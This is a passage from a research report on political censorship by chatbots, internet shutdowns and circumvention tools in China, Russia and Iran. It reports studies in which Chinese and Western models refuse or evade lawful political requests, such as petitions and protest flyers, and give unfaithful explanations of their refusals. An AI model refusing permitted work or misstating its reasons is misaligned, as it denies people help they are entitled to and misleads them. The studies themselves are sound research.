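Chinese rules encourage companies to use all five. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that the internet regulator counted 238 services that completed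 registration in 2024. The regulator also checks services after release. During a campaign in 2025, it reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content.

Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard, issued in 2025, that sets numerical targets for developers. They must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and at least 96% must pass. To test the finished model, they need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random 1,000. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a report that the regulator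 asks for far more test questions, between 20,000 and 70,000. The regulator reportedly also asks for 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

A model that passes the standard's test can still give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and it may answer the same question differently each time. This is a problem for a company that could be punished over a single embarrassing reply, and a separate filter is more predictable.

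### Word lists around the newest models

That may be why leading Chinese chatbots still use keyword blocking. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five of these chatbots in March 2025. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and put every version to each service five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the service, so they could see text that the service sent but that did not stay on the screen.

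Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once. Kimi blocked 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. The study counted only blocking by filters, not refusals trained into the model, so Doubao's low number does not show that it is an open service.

If a service blocked a question on input, it did so all five times, except for Baidu's chatbot, which almost never blocked questions on input. Four services blocked the question about Tiananmen Square in both forms of Chinese. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June, the date of the massacre. Every question blocked on input contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. WeChat's filters worked in much the same way in 2016 and had the same weakness, since the researchers could get past every filter by changing the wording.

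Output filters were much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a particular version of a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of them. This is partly because the model words its answer differently each time. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, it sent the browser a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek and Qwen had often sent nearly the whole answer by the time the filter removed it.

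Web search also makes chatbots harder to censor because it brings in uncensored pages. The sites that the five services linked to most often included Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, both of which China blocks. DeepSeek answered 88% of the questions for which it did not search the web, but only 22% of those for which it did. Search results may have introduced forbidden words, though DeepSeek may also have searched mainly on the most sensitive subjects.

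These findings seem to conflict with Gazzetta's report that DeepSeek blocks meanings rather than keywords. Both could be right, because a word list can filter questions before they reach a model that has itself learned to avoid a subject. The companies could use their language models to judge each question by its meaning, but a word list is quicker, cheaper and easier to demonstrate to an inspector.

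### Refusals and evasions by the model

Most other studies query the models through a programming interface (API), which bypasses some of the filters in the public apps. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked each model the full set 100 times. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in Chinese.

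| Model | Year tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from the United States | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. The evidence that they were less accurate is weaker. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Censorship could explain this error, but language models also invent biographies of people they know little about.

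Pan and Xu tested whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that censored Chinese text in the training data was not the only cause. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, although this might also be because it was developed at a university. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause but say that their study cannot prove it.

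A model can also avoid a subject without refusing. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 topics from articles that China had censored. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. R1 returned an error or nothing on 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened on any of the 20 topics unrelated to China that they also tested.

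The keyword test is crude, because it counts a good answer in different words as suppression and misses an answer that includes the keyword but leaves out the substance. To look for such omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answer with R1's. R1's answers tended to leave out language about transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation. Because the second model came from the same company, it may have avoided some of the same language, so the comparison could miss some suppression.

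Chatbots can also censor images. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models with 200 images likely to trigger censorship. They measured how often the models responded and how their descriptions differed in wording and meaning, and found censorship at several layers of the services. Because they chose sensitive images, the test does not show how often the models censor ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that refusals depend on political context, because they changed only a few words in each request. All the requests concerned lawful, peaceful activity. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in another country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi supplied a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

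The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that only criticised it. In Roberts's terms, this is friction. People can write a petition without a chatbot, so a refusal slows organisers down but does not stop them. This friction can also be hard to notice. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to the political requests were evasions rather than open refusals, compared with 2% in English. Evasions are harder for outsiders to find and count than deleted posts, because usually only the person who asked sees them.

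### Chatbots made outside China

American models show a weaker version of the same pattern, although the Chinese rules do not apply to services offered only abroad. The four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in another country.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar difference across more countries. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies, using English prompts sent from Australia. It asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the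 United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The difference is too large to be easily explained by chance, but its size is uncertain because the study covers only ten places. The Board's figures for eight of the models show that the difference also varied widely between them.

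| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

One Google model refused 30% of requests about restrictive places, while another refused none. This suggests that the refusals are not a fixed company policy, let alone a response to a government order.

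A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it, as the Board points out. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4 responded that it could not make flyers against any specific political leader, but it produced one against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the Board asked. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the findings but got no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

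One possible cause is training to protect users. A flyer against the Saudi crown prince can put its author in prison, while a flyer against King Charles probably won't. A model trained to avoid putting people in danger would refuse more often where the laws are harsher, even if no government had asked it to. The Board also asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When they answered no about a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which could reflect either concern for safety or reluctance to help people organise.

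The safety explanation is more plausible because each flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, which suggested that the user was there. The Board warns that the models might also refuse to help people in Brisbane protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. This could be true, but the study did not test it. A prompt that placed the protest in Brisbane would help separate concern for the user from deference to a foreign law.

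Training data may also shape a model's political answers. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people. How favourable the descriptions were depended on the model's region of origin and the language of the prompt. American models also differed significantly from one another, so models can acquire different political leanings under the same government. Yang and Roberts argue, however, that governments can influence training data indirectly. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote in simplified Chinese. Posts written to flood social media could also influence models' answers if developers collect them for training.

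Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish safety refusals from censorship by removing whatever might be harmful in a request. They reduced each of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to its topics, then asked the model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal of this harmless question as censorship and found it in most of the seven models they tested. However, such a refusal could also come from an overly broad safety rule, since a model trained to avoid helping terrorists might refuse to discuss terrorism at all.

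### Alignment as a tool for censors

Developers use "alignment" to mean making a model behave as intended. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning that they can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. The procedure that trains a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb works just as well for questions about a massacre, because it doesn't depend on which questions the developer chooses. Research that makes refusals harder to evade therefore also helps censors.

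Methods of controlling a chatbot's answers differ in cost and depth. Filtering the original training data is very expensive but changes what the model knows. Further training costs less and has lasting effects, though users can sometimes get around them. Hidden instructions added to each conversation cost almost nothing and can be changed in minutes, but their effect is shallow and can be unpredictable. Elon Musk, for example, said he would fix answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. The company then gave Grok a new instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and it praised Hitler.

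As that case shows, the danger does not come only from authoritarian governments. Ball and Hackemann also cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove diversity instructions from their models. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in chatbots' factual answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the commission's concern speculative but thinks the Oversight Board found a real problem. Courts in democracies can limit what a government demands, but Ball and Hackemann note that the US Constitution may protect a company that slants its own model.

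The best reply to the dual-use argument is that censors do not need advanced alignment. China bans foreign chatbots, and its own companies still rely on word lists that are much older than language models. Stopping alignment research would leave those methods in place while making models more likely to help criminals. Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue, and they call for independent audits, better tests for political suppression and enough competing models that users can switch.

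Alignment adds more to censorship than this reply suggests. When an answer vanishes from the screen, the user knows that something has been censored. A model trained to change the subject gives no such sign, so the company can more easily deny that it withheld anything. Trained refusals can also spread further than filters. DeepSeek's input and output filters run on its own servers, but anyone can download its models and build other products with them. A foreign company's product built this way may keep the refusals even without the filters, and its customers may not know that the model was made in China.

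## Whether targeted suppression is replacing shutdowns

Governments impose slightly more internet shutdowns each year, whereas the number would be falling if cheap software for reading and hiding posts were replacing them. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023, in *Rising repression meets global resistance*. They compile the figures for Access Now, a digital rights group, with help from a coalition of more than 360 organisations.

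The count of shutdowns for 2026 is incomplete, but Uganda cut internet access during its January election, and Iran imposed two national blackouts. UNESCO warned in January that several governments facing large demonstrations had already imposed blanket shutdowns (UN Geneva, 2026).

### What the counts can show

| Access Now's count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shutdowns | 289 | 304 | 313 |
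| Shutdowns that blocked a communications platform | 58 | 77 | 94 |
| Other shutdowns | 231 | 227 | 219 |

The whole increase came from platform blocks, while other shutdowns became slightly rarer. Governments often block an app because they can't get its owner to remove posts, so the trend suggests that many of them still lack the control that selective censorship requires, even though blocking an app does less damage than a blackout. Other blocks had little to do with dissent. Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another, and the 2025 count includes the 14 hours when TikTok went offline in the United States under a national security law.

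Access Now's 2025 figure for Venezuela includes blocks on X and Signal that began in August 2024, so a block that a government never lifts can add to the total every year. Worldwide, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026. Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea, has had no internet access since July 2024, when the government cracked down on protesters there. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns like this one are increasing each year.

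Other trackers count fewer shutdowns than Access Now. The Internet Society counted 916 over seven years, or about 131 a year. Its *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) explains that shutdowns in a single neighbourhood or a thinly populated area are hard to confirm with technical measurements. Many of Access Now's cases are this local. Myanmar accounts for 95 of its 313, mostly in villages and townships in war zones, where local groups report them. Access Now's count probably leaves out some real shutdowns too, because it includes an incident only if there is good evidence that someone caused it deliberately, according to FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026). The VPN company Surfshark counted 56 new restrictions in ten Asian countries in 2025, as reported in TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026), whereas Access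 Now counted 65 in India alone.

Counts also depend on what a tracker treats as one shutdown. Iraq cut the internet 52 times during school exams in 2025, but Access Now counts these as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. This helps explain why it lists 11 exam shutdowns worldwide while the Internet Society lists 59. Access Now also lists only 17 shutdowns by Russia on its own territory. Its partners report hundreds or even thousands of disruptions there since May 2025, but it is still checking those reports. Given this uncertainty, a rise of nine from one year to the next is weak evidence of a real increase.

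Better software for reading social media posts could replace only some of these shutdowns. Of the 313, 125 happened during armed conflict and 11 during exams, and reading posts doesn't stop a drone or a student cheating with a hidden earpiece. Protests and elections, when governments are most likely to worry about what people post, account for 70 shutdowns, or 22%.

The Internet Society recorded 49 protest-related shutdowns in 2019 and 23 in 2024. This drop looks more favourable to the replacement theory, but the timing is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The number fell sharply after 2019, before language models were widely used, and rose again in 2024, when they were spreading fast.

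The total may also be rising because governments copy each other. In the Internet Society's data, a country with no previous shutdown had a 9.5% chance of imposing its first in a given year if a neighbour had imposed one the year before, and a 1% chance otherwise. Neighbours also share wars and crises, so imitation may explain only part of the difference.

The rising total is evidence against replacement so far, but it can't show how many shutdowns there would have been without AI. If unrest would otherwise have led to 340 shutdowns in 2025 and targeted suppression using AI replaced 27 of them, the total would still be 313.

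Individual countries provide a better test, though an imperfect one. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017. It has also cut the time platforms have to remove material flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*). This might be a case of targeted suppression replacing shutdowns, but the new deadline came between June 2025 and May 2026, so it can explain at most part of the low count for 2025. Bangladesh had its first year without a shutdown in a decade, but the reason was an uprising that removed the prime minister in 2024.

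Pakistan and Myanmar are evidence that targeted suppression is not replacing shutdowns. Both buy firewalls from the Chinese company Geedge, yet Pakistan imposed at least 20 shutdowns in 2025 and Myanmar's military 76. However, Geedge's equipment cannot read encrypted posts, so these cases are weak evidence about what a government could do with a language model on a platform it controlled.

### Two blackouts in Iran

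Iran's first blackout of 2026 began on 8 January, during the protests. Only about 3% of Iranian networks still responded to test messages from IODA, a monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. For about ten days the shutdown also disrupted Iran's domestic network, which carries local websites and apps. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) calls the shutdown a rushed, "blunt force" reaction. By 12 February a rights group had confirmed that 7,002 people had been killed, including some security personnel, and was investigating more than 11,730 other cases. Vesteinsson cites estimates of up to 30,000 deaths.

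Iran's authorities restored part of the country's internet connection in late January, then cut it again for 88 days when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Access to the global internet stayed at about 1% of its pre-war level, according to NetBlocks figures in SBS (2026), but the domestic network kept running. Iran had tried this approach in June 2025, during a war with Israel, when it began letting approved sites back online within a day.

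Freedom House calls the wartime blackout the longest national shutdown in the 16 years of its survey. The Internet Society's records include an earlier national shutdown of 102 days, so whether the blackout was a world record depends on the tracker's definition of a national shutdown.

Some people never lost access because the authorities had given them "white SIM cards", which bypass the state's filters. By law these are for businesses, academics and journalists at approved outlets, but in practice they also go to hard-line politicians, according to CNTI's *Internet Shutdowns, Press Freedom and the Global Information Crisis*. On 14 April the government officially launched Internet Pro, the paid service for approved users. IODA then recorded a small rise in the use of Google Maps, which was not available on the domestic network.

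The blackout ended after a dispute within the state. On 25 May a committee the president had set up voted nine to two to restore access, and connections began to return the next day. Within hours a court suspended the committee's powers, but the restoration went ahead. The president's office defended it by citing a national poll in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions and 47.5% reported harm to their business or income.

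Access did not return to normal at once. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), by a group that monitors Iran's internet, reports that one measure of network capacity had recovered to 86% of its earlier level, while traffic had reached only about 60% of its pre-January level by 28 May. People's devices were online again, but each was transferring less data than Filterwatch had ever recorded. Filterwatch believes the government opened the connections so that monitors would register a recovery, but deliberately kept them slow. The head of the state company that runs the network said traffic simply takes several days to recover after such a long disruption. Figures from the first three days can't show which explanation is right.

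Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) reports that two months later Iranians spent an average of 4 hours and 3 minutes a day online, 39% below the global average. A comparison with the time Iranians spent online before the war would be better evidence of continued throttling.

Iran's leaders still disagree about censorship. In September 2026 the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering weakens the state's control by driving people to VPNs, the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reported. Abedi (2026) reports in *Iran’s internet bill targets anonymity by tying accounts to real identities* that in November parliament was considering a bill that would make online services verify their users' identities. Such a law would make repression more targeted, even without language models, because it would be easier to find and punish the person who wrote a particular post.

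### Mobile shutdowns in Russia

Russia cuts mobile internet region by region, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones. But some affected regions, such as Omsk and Tyumen, are far from the front, and many shutdowns took place where there had been no drone attacks. In November 2025 officials restricted mobile internet in parts of the Ulyanovsk region and said the restrictions would last until the war ended. In February 2026 parliament let the FSB, the security service, demand shutdowns from mobile operators. Mediazona reports that lawmakers removed a clause requiring a security threat, so the FSB now needs only a presidential decree. In March 2026 central Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days.

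Russia's whitelist began with 57 entries, including banks, the government services portal, large online shops, state media and the messenger MAX. During shutdowns around the Victory Day holiday in May 2026, people reported that even whitelisted sites would not load.

The whitelist also gives the government power over companies, because a business left off it loses its customers during a shutdown. Banks that refused to install the FSB's interception equipment lost their places on it, and the digital ministry threatened to remove companies that kept serving VPN users.

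*Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russia and Iran both used shutdowns to push people onto domestic services. When only MAX, a Russian messaging app, works, some people will move their conversations there from WhatsApp, whose messages the state can't read. The state would then have more messages to scan with a language model. Shutdowns can therefore make selective censorship easier, so governments are more likely to use both. However, many Russians resist using MAX, and even officials have bought separate phones for it because they do not trust it.

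### How whitelists make blackouts cheaper

A whitelist needs no language model, because the equipment only has to recognise where a connection is going, not understand what people write.

In the imaginary country used earlier, with a GDP of $100 billion, a five-day blackout cost $82 million. If approved sites carry 60% of the country's digital business, and all of that business continues during the blackout, the loss falls to $33 million. The government could then keep the blackout going for twelve and a half days before the loss reached $82 million.

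Tiered access approves people rather than sites, so it protects domestic trade less well. If a random 10% of people had an open connection, both the buyer and the seller would have one in only 1% of potential sales. IODA cites Factnameh's finding that Iran's online retail sector collapsed even though some businesses had tiered access through Internet Pro. Tiered access works better for exporters, because their customers are abroad, and it keeps influential people content.

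Iran's second blackout, during which approved services stayed online, lasted more than four times as long as its first. This fits the idea that whitelists make long blackouts easier to bear, but the second blackout happened during a war, and the government might have kept it going no matter how much harm it caused.

### What a government needs in order to switch

To use a language model instead of an internet shutdown, a government needs control over the platforms people use, text that software can read, enough computing power and staff, and time to react.

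| | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over platforms | Strong: popular platforms are Chinese and obey orders | Growing: VK and MAX obey, but many people reach foreign services through VPNs | Partial: domestic apps obey, but many people use VPNs |
| Readable text | Most posts and many private chats | Mainly on domestic services | Mainly on domestic services |
| Computing and staff | A large commercial industry | A large budget, mostly for filtering traffic | Little public evidence |
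| Time to react | Short in a sudden crisis | Short in a sudden crisis | Short in a sudden crisis |

China comes closest to meeting these conditions, partly because it permanently blocks foreign platforms. The Internet Society counts this block as the longest shutdown in its data, at 2,556 days by the end of 2025, although the block began before the count did. Selective censorship in China therefore depends on a continuing shutdown. China seems to need blackouts less often, since Access Now lists only two shutdowns of any kind there in 2025. Language models are not the original reason for this, because human censors were already removing most posts about protests in 2011.

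Russia, by contrast, let people use Western platforms for years and began blocking the largest ones only after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. By then millions of Russians were used to foreign services. WhatsApp alone had more than 100 million users in Russia, according to its owner, Meta. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages, censors could not use a language model to screen them, even if the model were free.

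Myanmar's military is fighting a civil war and does not control the whole country. Eight other groups or governments imposed shutdowns there in 2025. A filter on a domestic social network would do little for an army that wants to cut off a township before an air strike. In Tamu, near the Indian border, people have learned to take cover when their phones lose signal.

### Sudden crises and hidden violence

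Even a government that controls its platforms may react too slowly to stop a video from spreading. If the number of copies doubles every 20 minutes, one copy becomes 512 in three hours, which is how long India gives platforms to obey a removal order. Software can act sooner, but only if it recognises the video.

A filter also has to catch nearly every copy of a video. Suppose each copy that people see leads to five new uploads, and the filter removes 90% of them before anyone watches. On average, each visible copy then produces only half a visible copy, so the video dies out. If people are angrier and each copy leads to 15 uploads, 1.5 get through and the video keeps spreading, though much more slowly than it would without the filter. Starting from one copy, the fourth round of uploads adds about five visible copies instead of about 50,000. That might satisfy a government facing a small protest,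 but one that fears a single video could start an uprising may not accept the risk.

A government that is using violence has another reason to cut off the internet entirely. Access Now counted 70 shutdowns in 21 countries in 2025 that coincided with murder, torture, apparent war crimes or similar abuses in the same area. This overlap doesn't prove that the governments wanted to hide the abuses. But a blackout can usually stop a witness from sending a video to a journalist abroad, at least for a time, and a filter on domestic platforms cannot.

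During Tanzania's election in October 2025, security forces attacked protesters and the government cut off the internet for five days. According to a Tanzanian activist quoted by Rosson and Anthonio, people recorded the killings, sent out what they could in small batches and used the rest as evidence once the blackout ended. The blackout only delayed the evidence, but a delay can still help a government because there is less outside pressure during the violence. Gohdes's research also suggests that the Syrian state used blackouts for military advantage.

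Governments can also sometimes deny a blackout. Outside India, where the law requires the government to publish its orders, the authorities acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns during protests in 2025. Cameroon lost much of its internet connection for a day in October 2025, while people were protesting during the vote count. Two operators blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service returned quickly, while the Internet Society treats the cause as disputed. Selective censorship is usually easier to deny than a blackout, but the difference is smaller when a government can plausibly blame the blackout on a cable fault.

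### What a government would save

The filter in the earlier example, with its human reviewers, costs about $33 million a year. A five-day blackout costs society more than that but costs the treasury only about $12 million, so a government that pays for the filter has to prevent three such blackouts a year to break even. The government saves nothing if it buys the filter and still orders the blackouts, as Russia does with its own filtering system.

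Whitelists further weaken the financial case for replacing shutdowns with a filter. When approved sites stay online, each shutdown costs the treasury only about $5 million, so the filter would have to prevent seven a year to pay for itself. The filter is easier to justify if the platforms pay for it, as they do in China, because almost any saving is then a gain for the government. But only a government with power over the platforms can make them pay.

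The political benefit of targeted suppression could be much larger. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered under new rules. Mass protests followed, driven partly by anger about corruption and the economy, and more than 75 people were reportedly killed. The government lifted the block after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Quietly removing selected posts might have caused much less anger, but the government could hardly have relied on companies that had not even registered to delete posts on its behalf.

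## Technical defences: circumvention, encryption and independent connections

People facing censorship have tools of their own, but each one works against only some of the measures a government can take.

| Defence | What it works against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention tool, such as a VPN | Blocked or throttled sites and apps | Needs a working connection abroad |
| End-to-end encryption | Software or staff reading private messages | Does not protect a phone that the police can unlock |
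| Satellite terminal | Blackouts | Few people have one |
| Mesh app, which passes messages directly between nearby phones | Blackouts | Short range |
| Rewording a post with a language model | Keyword filters | A filter may understand the new wording too |

None of the first four stops a domestic platform from deleting or hiding a post. Someone in Beijing can use a VPN to post on X instead of Weibo, but few people in China will see the post.

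### Hiding among traffic that is costly to block

A VPN sends encrypted traffic through a server abroad, but the censor can block the connection if it looks like a VPN. Newer tools therefore imitate traffic that the government needs to keep running. VLESS, a protocol popular in Russia, makes its traffic look like an ordinary encrypted visit to a website. Banks and shops depend on such visits, so blocking everything that looks like one would severely disrupt ordinary business.

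This protection lasts only as long as the censor cannot tell disguised traffic from ordinary traffic. Lantern's *ML / statistical classifier*, a page of research summaries, describes an experimental classifier called AEGIS that uses features such as packet size and timing. In its main test, it caught 99.5% of disguised traffic and wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary traffic. But it caught only 1.17% when a person was browsing through VLESS, because the person's clicks and pauses determined the timing.

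A censor could identify VPN servers even if its classifier flags only 1.17% of their connections, by counting the flags for each server. Suppose that a VPN server and an ordinary web server each handle 1,000 connections a day, and that the classifier's errors are random. The VPN server would get about 12 flags a day and the ordinary server about two. If the censor blocked every server with ten or more flags, it would block 73% of VPN servers on the first day, but only about one ordinary server in 12,000. Real errors are not random, so some harmless servers would look suspicious every day.

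According to Lantern, researchers have simulated a similar strategy with much better classifiers. The simulated censor cut off nearly all users of circumvention tools within 30 rounds, though at worst it also blocked about 30% of servers not used for circumvention. Snowflake, a tool that routes people through temporary connections lent by volunteers, was much harder to block. Over 94% of its users got a working connection within two rounds, because no volunteer's connection stays in use long enough to be flagged many times.

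Small servers have a similar advantage. AEGIS would flag a server with 20 connections a day about once every four days. Many Russians already share small servers for other reasons. TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web* describes families that share one VPN account and cooperatives of dozens of people who split the cost of a server.

### Russia's 92% target

VPN downloads from Google Play in Russia reached 9.2 million in March 2026, about 14 times the March 2025 figure, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). The download count overstates the number of new users, because people replace apps that stop working. Some people keep several and may still have days when none works, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025). The five most popular apps had 7.3 million active users at the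 end of 2025. In an April 2026 survey, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 45 said they used a VPN.

The survey figure comes from Kolomychenko's *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (2026), which also reports that in 2025 the government told Roskomnadzor to make VPN blocking 92% effective by 2030. Nobody has defined "effective". TechRadar's *Russia's censor body, Roskomnadzor, wants to block 92% of VPN apps* notes that it could refer to apps, traffic or people. If Roskomnadzor blocked 92 of 100 VPN services and everyone moved to the other eight, it would meet a target measured in apps without cutting anyone off. Kolomychenko calls such vague goals standard bureaucratic practice, because they let an agency claim success whatever happens.

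In July 2026 she judged that Roskomnadzor's filters could not deal with protocols like VLESS and that neither side was likely to win a clear victory. Instagram and YouTube were still among the most popular sites in Russia.

Blocking seems to have become faster since then. Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*, describes an analysis of about 1.3 million messages that VPN administrators posted over 15 months. On 5 November one administrator lost 19 addresses in a minute, and some new addresses worked for only about three minutes. Many servers came back on 7 November but failed again a day later. Another administrator's first server had lasted more than a year, the next two about 40 days each, and the latest one lasted four days.

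The acceleration coincided with the completion of Roskomnadzor's machine-learning filter, but no direct evidence connects the two. The messages come from a single online community, and nobody checked them against network measurements. Complaints can also have other causes. They peaked on 15 August, when the cooling apparently failed at a data centre abroad.

Tests on the Russian operator Beeline, which Lantern summarises, are better evidence that statistical software is involved. Connections worked for 5 to 15 minutes after the user turned on a VPN, then slowed and almost stopped. A filter looking for a known signature would normally act at once, so the delay suggests that the software was collecting data on the connection first. The tests do not show how many VPN users the software detects across the country.

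Russia also has ways to restrict VPNs without recognising their traffic. It has ordered mobile operators to disable a common way to pay for VPNs, through Apple accounts, and in summer 2026 it banned Russian hosting companies from serving them. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* reports that in October officials were considering a cap on each person's foreign traffic. Most VPN servers are abroad, so traffic through them counts as foreign, even when the user is visiting Russian sites.

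An earlier proposal, for mobile networks only, would have charged 150 rubles for each foreign gigabyte above 15 a month. Someone who uses 40 gigabytes a month, 10 of them from foreign sites, would pay nothing without a VPN. With a VPN always on, all 40 would count as foreign, and the charge would be 3,750 rubles. Even perfectly disguising the VPN traffic would not avoid the charge, which depends on where the data goes. But a cap would also affect people without VPNs, since many Russian web pages load images and fonts from abroad.

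VPNs did not prevent Telegram from losing half its news audience in Russia. The number of users had fallen only slightly in the first quarter of 2026, but in April Russia blocked the app almost completely, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). By July the share of Russians who got news from Telegram channels had halved to about a tenth, according to Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). Many of those who stopped presumably knew how to get a VPN but decided that Telegram was no longer worth the trouble, which is the effect this kind of censorship is meant to have.

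In Iran, VPNs are useful mainly between blackouts. During blackouts, with access to the global internet at about 1% of its normal level, most people had no foreign connection for a VPN to disguise. People with unfiltered "white SIM cards" could share their connections, but the authorities know who holds those cards.

### The Beijing experiment

A circumvention tool helps only people who want to see what the government blocks. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested how many people do. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep the ordinary censored internet or to receive a free circumvention tool for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with quizzes that paid a few dollars for correct answers. They could see which foreign sites the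 students with the tool visited.

Free access to a circumvention tool had little effect on its own. Nearly half of the students in China who were given one never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* With encouragement, the average time students spent on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

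Encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in 2016, months after the quizzes had ended, they spent an average of 9 minutes on the *New York Times*, compared with 2 minutes for students who had only the tool. When the free access ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep it. Fear probably had not held them back before, because a newsletter and a quiz do nothing to reduce the risk of punishment.

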